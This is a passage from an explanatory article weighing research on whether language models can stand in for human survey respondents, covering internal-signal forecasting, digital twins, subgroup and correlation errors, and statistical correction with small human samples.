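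Some of the flatness may come from the method. Ball and colleagues turned the m values into shares by dividing each party's value by the total. A model turns its scores into word probabilities with an exponential function, which enlarges differences. Scores of 3 and 2 become 60% and 40% by division, but 73% and 27% with the exponential function. The internal shares are therefore not the vote shares that the model's answers would have produced, and those answers may not be equally flat.

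### Alignment, a good total and the wording of the prompt

The internal shares of most base models favoured the AfD, with Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma as exceptions. In the aligned models, the shares moved towards the centre-right CDU and, to a lesser extent, the parties to its left. This difference may help explain why the political bias of synthetic samples varies between studies. GPT-3.5 and the three models that Ma and colleagues used were all aligned models.

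The base model Qwen2.5-7B came closest to the real result, with a Wasserstein distance of only 0.0127 from the survey. This distance measures how much of one distribution has to be moved, and how far, to turn it into the other. But the model's entropy within groups did not match GLES, so the close overall match hid errors within groups, as in the invented example of groups A and B.

Ball and colleagues also reworded the persona prompts without changing their meaning and measured how much the party shares changed. The shares changed considerably for some models. The researchers had wondered whether high entropy could indicate sensitivity to wording, since a model with no clear preference might be easier to influence. Groups with higher entropy were more sensitive in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but less sensitive in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and there was no consistent pattern across the models. For now,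 researchers have to try several versions of a prompt to find out how much its wording affects the results.

### Too little variety and too much spread

Ma and colleagues found too little variety in what models write, at least in Mixtral and in Llama 2 with a single trait, as Bisbee and colleagues had with ChatGPT. Ball and colleagues found too much spread, but in the models' internal scores, so both results can be true.

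Suppose the internal scores give every persona 22% for the CDU and a little less for each of the other five parties. The entropy is high because the split is nearly even. But if the model always writes the highest-scoring party, all 1,000 synthetic respondents vote CDU and the entropy of the written answers is zero. In both cases the model has failed to distinguish between personas. This is only a possible explanation, because the studies also used different questions and mostly different models, and nobody has yet compared the two measures on the same answers.

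The follow-up study, *Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026), offers some support. It reports that aligned models tend to concentrate their output probabilities on a few categories, while their internal signals are spread more widely.

### Can the internal signals improve a forecast?

The same four authors take a more hopeful view in the 2026 paper. If useful information gets lost between a model's internal scores and its answer, researchers might do better by reading the scores directly. The authors call this mechanistic forecasting and tested it on seven models and six national elections, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. They averaged over ten versions of each persona prompt to reduce the effect of wording.

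They also checked more carefully that they had found the right vectors. They kept a value vector only if reversing its effect made the party's name less likely. In another test, they gave the models personas and asked non-political questions, such as which ice cream flavour the person would order. Strengthening the chosen vectors raised the score for party names even on these questions, while strengthening randomly chosen vectors had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the chosen vectors influence whether the model names a party.

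The internal signals often matched the surveys more closely than the output probabilities did. The advantage was clearest for age, education and employment in the United States and the United Kingdom, and weaker for demographic traits in New Zealand and for views on immigration in Germany. Putting the same party positions into the prompt often gave worse results than reading the internal signals, so the extra data alone do not explain the gain.

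Even the closer method can be far off, and a researcher has to know in advance which method to trust. Ball and colleagues suggest using the internal signals when the output probabilities are widely spread, with a normalised entropy above 0.85. Their analysis concentrates on cases in which the internal signals had already performed better. It shows where the gains were large, but gives less evidence of how often the rule would pick the worse method, which a researcher without a survey for comparison would need to know. Ball and colleagues call the method "a complement to, not a substitute for, representative surveys", which agrees with what Kreuter has said elsewhere.

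Mechanistic forecasting also requires access to a model's internal numbers, so outside researchers can't use it on closed commercial models. The largest model in the 2026 study had 14 billion parameters, and most of the models in the Munich studies date from 2023 and 2024, so current systems may have different error rates. The studies also cover only vote choice and one open question about Germany's problems.

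Past elections are also a doubtful test of forecasting. Four of the six elections in the 2026 study took place between 2019 and 2021, before developers trained any of the models, so the results could have been in the training text. When Ma and colleagues directly asked Llama 2 for the result of the 2017 German election, it gave largely accurate percentages. A model that has learned a result might reproduce it without representing any of the voters correctly.

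## How do these views hold up against the case for synthetic samples?

The Munich studies gave small models a few facts about each person. Supporters of synthetic samples can fairly reply that a model might do better with more information about each person or a better way of answering. Several projects offer some support for this.

### The most encouraging results

Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans at length and gave the transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answered survey questions as each of those people. Researchers use the term "digital twin" for a synthetic respondent based on detailed data about one real person. Park's twins scored 85% on the General Social Survey. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) explains that this score is the share of answers the twins got right divided by the share people repeated when asked the same questions again. If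 people repeat 80% of their answers and the twins match 68%, the score is 85%. Another project, Twin-2K-500, made twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. Those twins got 72% of new answers right and scored 88%, which implies that people repeated about 82% of their own answers.

It is reasonable to allow for people's inconsistency, but accuracy can be high simply because most people give the same answer. If 90% of people say yes to a question, a twin that always says yes is right 90% of the time, but a researcher learns nothing from it about who says no. The correlation between twins' answers and their humans' answers is a stricter test because it depends on whether the twins capture differences between people. Peng and colleagues ran 19 preregistered studies with twins based on rich personal data, and *Answering the persona, not the person* reports that the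 average correlation in them was only about 0.2.

Wang (2026) notes in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* that Park and colleagues' twins had smaller gaps in accuracy between racial and ideological groups than agents given only demographic traits. The twins had no such advantage in economic games, according to the research notes *AI-generated survey data*. Each twin requires a person who agrees to a long interview, so the method might save on later surveys of the same people but cannot supply the views of those who refuse.

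In a market research study, Maier and colleagues (2025) asked language models to respond to new personal-care products in free text instead of choosing a number. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the embeddings of reference statements for each point on a rating scale. A response like "I'd probably give it a go" would be most similar to the statement for "likely to buy" and somewhat similar to its neighbours, so it becomes a set of probabilities across the scale.

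They tested this on 57 product surveys with 9,300 human responses, and the synthetic ranking of the products reached about 90% of human test-retest reliability. If repeating the surveys with people gave results that correlated with the first ones at 0.80, for example, a score of 90% would mean that the synthetic results correlated with the human ones at 0.72. Unlike Park and colleagues' score, this one compares products and does not require any synthetic shopper to resemble a particular person. PyMC Labs developed Maier and colleagues' method in a joint effort with Colgate-Palmolive, which sells products of this kind. As vendor and client, both have reasons to want it to work, though the number of surveys makes this more than a hand-picked demonstration.

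Experiments also provide good evidence for synthetic samples. Wang cites work by Ashokkumar and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 could predict treatment effects in 70 nationally representative US survey experiments. A treatment effect is a difference between two groups, such as people who read a message and people who did not. If a model makes both groups three points too liberal, the error cancels out when they are compared, but in a poll the same error would leave the estimate three points off.

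### Are the totals right?

Kreuter's clearest objection, in her May 2025 speech, was that synthetic personas had not solved nonresponse bias. The 2026 tests give little reason to change that conclusion. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) report that synthetic surveys with digital twins did a poor job of estimating public opinion.

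The polling firm Verasight, which sells access to human respondents, reports results for a digital-twin system called THESEUS. The system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress, both questions that pollsters ask constantly. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Using newer models, combining models and adding live news did not improve the answers, and some of these changes made them worse.

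Increasing the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because adding respondents can't correct an error they all share. With a random sample of people, the same increase would cut the margin of error from about 4.4 points to 1.4.

Most of these tests compare synthetic answers with those of people who took a survey, so they cannot show whether a model is right about people who never take surveys. An election result can show this, at least for voters, because the count includes those who ignore pollsters. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points across 14 races, while averages of real polls from the same day missed it by 6.4. (Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.)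 The gap is smaller than one might expect, and 14 races in one year are a small sample.

Outside the United States, the match between simulated and real answers may come mostly from the country named in the persona. Wang took 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey and had two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answer 42 questions as each of them. When personas gave only gender, age and year of birth, adding the country raised the typical correlation with real country averages from about zero to 0.52. Richer profiles, with details such as income, education and politics, did not consistently improve the results further. The models apparently relied on a general picture of opinion in each country and applied it to everyone from there.

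Wang also tried estimating a country's average from those of its neighbours, without a language model. This method came closer to the true averages than every version of the synthetic sample and ranked the countries about as well. That is strong evidence against these two models, but both are small and date from 2024, so it is weaker evidence about current ones.

### Are the groups right?

Rothschild, Kreuter and their coauthors wanted tests of whether synthetic samples are valid for subgroups, including whether they reproduce the disagreement within each group. The recent results are probably worst on subgroups. Smith and colleagues found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026), reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some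 answers look nearly universal.

Verasight also found large errors within groups: 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the whole sample. But its synthetic groups were too similar, because the model pulled each of them towards an even split. So a researcher can't shrink the differences between synthetic groups by a standard amount, since in another study those differences may already be too small.

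*Answering the persona, not the person* helps explain why exaggeration happens. It matched 14,000 synthetic respondents one to one with people from 28 countries, using two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Among the real people, the traits in the persona accounted for 19% of the variation in answers. The variation due to those traits equaled 62% of all the human variation in Gemini's answers and 47% in GPT-5-mini's. Real people with the same age, country and values often disagree, but synthetic respondents who share those traits seldom do. Running the same persona again adds only 12% of the variation that the persona leaves unexplained among people.

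The models' answers matched the typical answer for a given profile more closely than real people's did, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.55 compared with 0.44. But their correlation with the answers of the specific person they were supposed to represent was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Such answers could be useful for roughly comparing broad groups, but they are useless for studying why people within a group differ. This pattern fits the Munich researchers' finding that Llama 2 greatly exaggerated the differences between East and West Germans' opinions.

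Newer models have not removed the concern about subgroups. Interviews seem to reduce it, at a price that defeats part of the purpose.

### Do the answers measure the right thing?

Survey researchers call a measurement valid if the answer reflects what the question is meant to find out. Some failures of validity can be fixed. In the European survey, some scales run in an unexpected direction, with a low number meaning strong agreement. When the prompt gave only the range of numbers, the model sometimes ranked countries backwards. Naming the ends of the scale in words stopped this. Maier and colleagues' free-text method addresses a similar problem, since the model never has to pick a number.

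It is harder to reproduce how real people's answers to different questions fit together. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) shows that a sample can match the totals for every question and still fail at this. For example, a survey might ask whether to raise taxes on the rich and whether to reduce immigration, and a quarter of real people might hold each of the four combinations of views. A model that produces only stereotypes might make half of its respondents want higher taxes but no cut in immigration, and the other half want a cut in immigration but no higher taxes. Support for each policy would then be 50%, as it is among real people, but no synthetic respondent would represent the half of real people who want both policies or neither.

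Kumagae and Kaneko therefore compared whole respondents, using 100 questions from each of two US surveys, the World Values Survey and the ANES. They matched each real person to the synthetic respondent with the most similar answers and found the distance within which 95% of people had a match. They then divided this by the same distance measured between real people. A ratio of 1 means the synthetic sample covers people as well as another human sample would, and a higher ratio means it leaves some people out.

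| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's totals corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each answer drawn separately from real people's answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Copula, which also keeps the links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The respondents in the third row make no sense as individuals, because each answer may come from a different person, but they covered the real population better than any of the six language models did. The comparison is a little unfair, as Kumagae and Kaneko acknowledge, because the last two methods used the answers of the same people they were compared with. A researcher who already had those answers would have little need for a synthetic sample.

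Four of the six were open models and the other two were small, cheap versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. The full-size GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, and some settings brought individual models level with the third row or past it. None of them beat the copula, a statistical model far simpler than any language model. There has been progress, and these are no longer the newest models, but Kreuter's worry in *Modernizing Data Collection* that synthetic data distort relationships between variables still applies to every model in this test. According to Kumagae and Kaneko, Park and colleagues have admitted a similar limit in their own agents, which can predict a person's answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes go together across the sample.

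Synthetic survey results need to be checked against people's answers, even when repeated runs agree. Jahn, Klinke and colleagues repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, using three human samples and 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic results became surprisingly reproducible but did not match people equally well, according to *Consistently Wrong*, a post on a research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). The survey was about a consumer product, a subject that ought to suit the method.

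### Correcting the answers with a small human sample

A middle course is to survey a small number of people and use their answers to correct the model's. Suppose a synthetic sample of a whole city puts support for a new tram line at 60%. The city also surveys a few hundred residents chosen at random. The model predicts 58% support among them, but only 52% say they are in favour. The model's estimate for these residents was six points too high, so the city subtracts six from 60 and gets 54%.

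The answer is 54% and not 52% because the model also suggests that the surveyed residents are slightly less keen than the city as a whole (58% against 60%). Whether this last adjustment helps depends on how good the model is, so statisticians add a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

corrected figure = λ × model's figure for everyone + (people's figure − λ × model's figure for the same people)

With λ = 1 the result is 60 + (52 − 58) = 54%. With λ = 0.2 it is 12 + (52 − 11.6) = 52.4%, and with λ = 0 the city ignores the model and reports 52%.

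Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the method on three US questions, about calorie intake, living standards compared with one's parents, and the Supreme Court. They generated answers in four ways, using four models, including GPT-4o mini, and corrected the results with 100 people's answers. The error in the table is the gap between the estimate and the true average, as a percentage of the true average. The last column shows how many more (or fewer) human answers would have given the same precision. Each range covers the four ways of generating answers, averaged over the three questions.

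| Method | Error | Change in effective number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic answers alone | 35–86% | – |
| Correction with λ = 1 | 7–19% | −43% to −32% |
| Correction with λ chosen from the data | 3–5% | +1% to +7% |

The fall in error is less impressive given how little weight the synthetic answers received. The best weight, λ, averaged about 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected figures came mostly from the 100 people. On average, the synthetic answers were worth between one and seven extra interviews, and in the best single case 14. At full weight, they made the estimate less precise than one from the 100 people alone.

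The gain is so small because the model's predictions correlate only weakly with people's real answers. If the synthetic sample is very large and λ has its best value, the gain in effective sample size is r²/(1 − r²), where r is that correlation. The correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in *Answering the persona, not the person* would give a gain of 7% to 9%, close to the upper end of what Krsteski and colleagues found with other models and questions. To make 100 interviews as precise as 200, a model would need a correlation of about 0.71. Better models could therefore make this method much more useful, but they would have to improve at predicting individuals, which is where they have been weakest.

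This partly provides the validation that Rothschild, Kreuter and their coauthors call for. It compares the model with real people on the actual question, and it gives a margin of error that researchers can defend, whereas the uncorrected samples' margins missed the true value too often. But correcting the total doesn't guarantee valid estimates for subgroups. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one correction to everybody, the error fell in six of the seven groups they checked but rose for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. The correction also leaves the individual synthetic answers as biased as before, so researchers can't use them to study how opinions are related. And each new question needs its own human answers.

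The method also can't repair nonresponse by itself. Krsteski and colleagues took their 100 people from those who had already answered the survey. In the tram example, if busy parents never reply, the city can measure the model's errors for everyone else but not for them. The 100 respondents also have to be real people rather than bots. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five bot accounts, each answering 200 online surveys a day for $1 apiece, could earn $30,000 a month. If such bots were among the respondents, the correction would partly compare one language model with another.

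### Testing a product and polling the public

Some of the dispute disappears once the purpose of the answers is specified. If people rate three toothpaste ideas at 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8 out of 5, and a synthetic sample rates them at 3.5, 3.9 and 4.3, the sample has ranked them correctly, so a company can use it to choose which idea to develop. But every rating is half a point too high, which would mislead a company forecasting sales or a pollster publishing the equivalent figures as public opinion. Maier and colleagues' 90% is a score for ranking ideas.

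Kreuter and her coauthors do not object to low-stakes uses of this kind. They recommended simulated data for checking a questionnaire's logic before fieldwork, much as Argyle and colleagues did, and *Answering the persona, not the person* also supports pretesting. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* describes a favourable paper that likewise recommends synthetic data for work done before research with humans. That paper found that estimates of how people would vote differed by 10 to 20 points between the platforms it compared. A difference that large might be acceptable to a company sorting through early ideas, but not to an election pollster.

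People disagree about digital twins, which some supporters present as stand-ins for particular people. Park and colleagues' 85% and Peng and colleagues' 0.2 are hard to reconcile if a stand-in must reflect how its human differs from other people. People also disagree about whether accuracy would be enough. Pew's researchers hold that "speaking to the public is essential to measuring public opinion", so they would not count even a perfect imitation as a poll. Kreuter has not gone that far, since her verdict in May 2025 was about how well the method worked.
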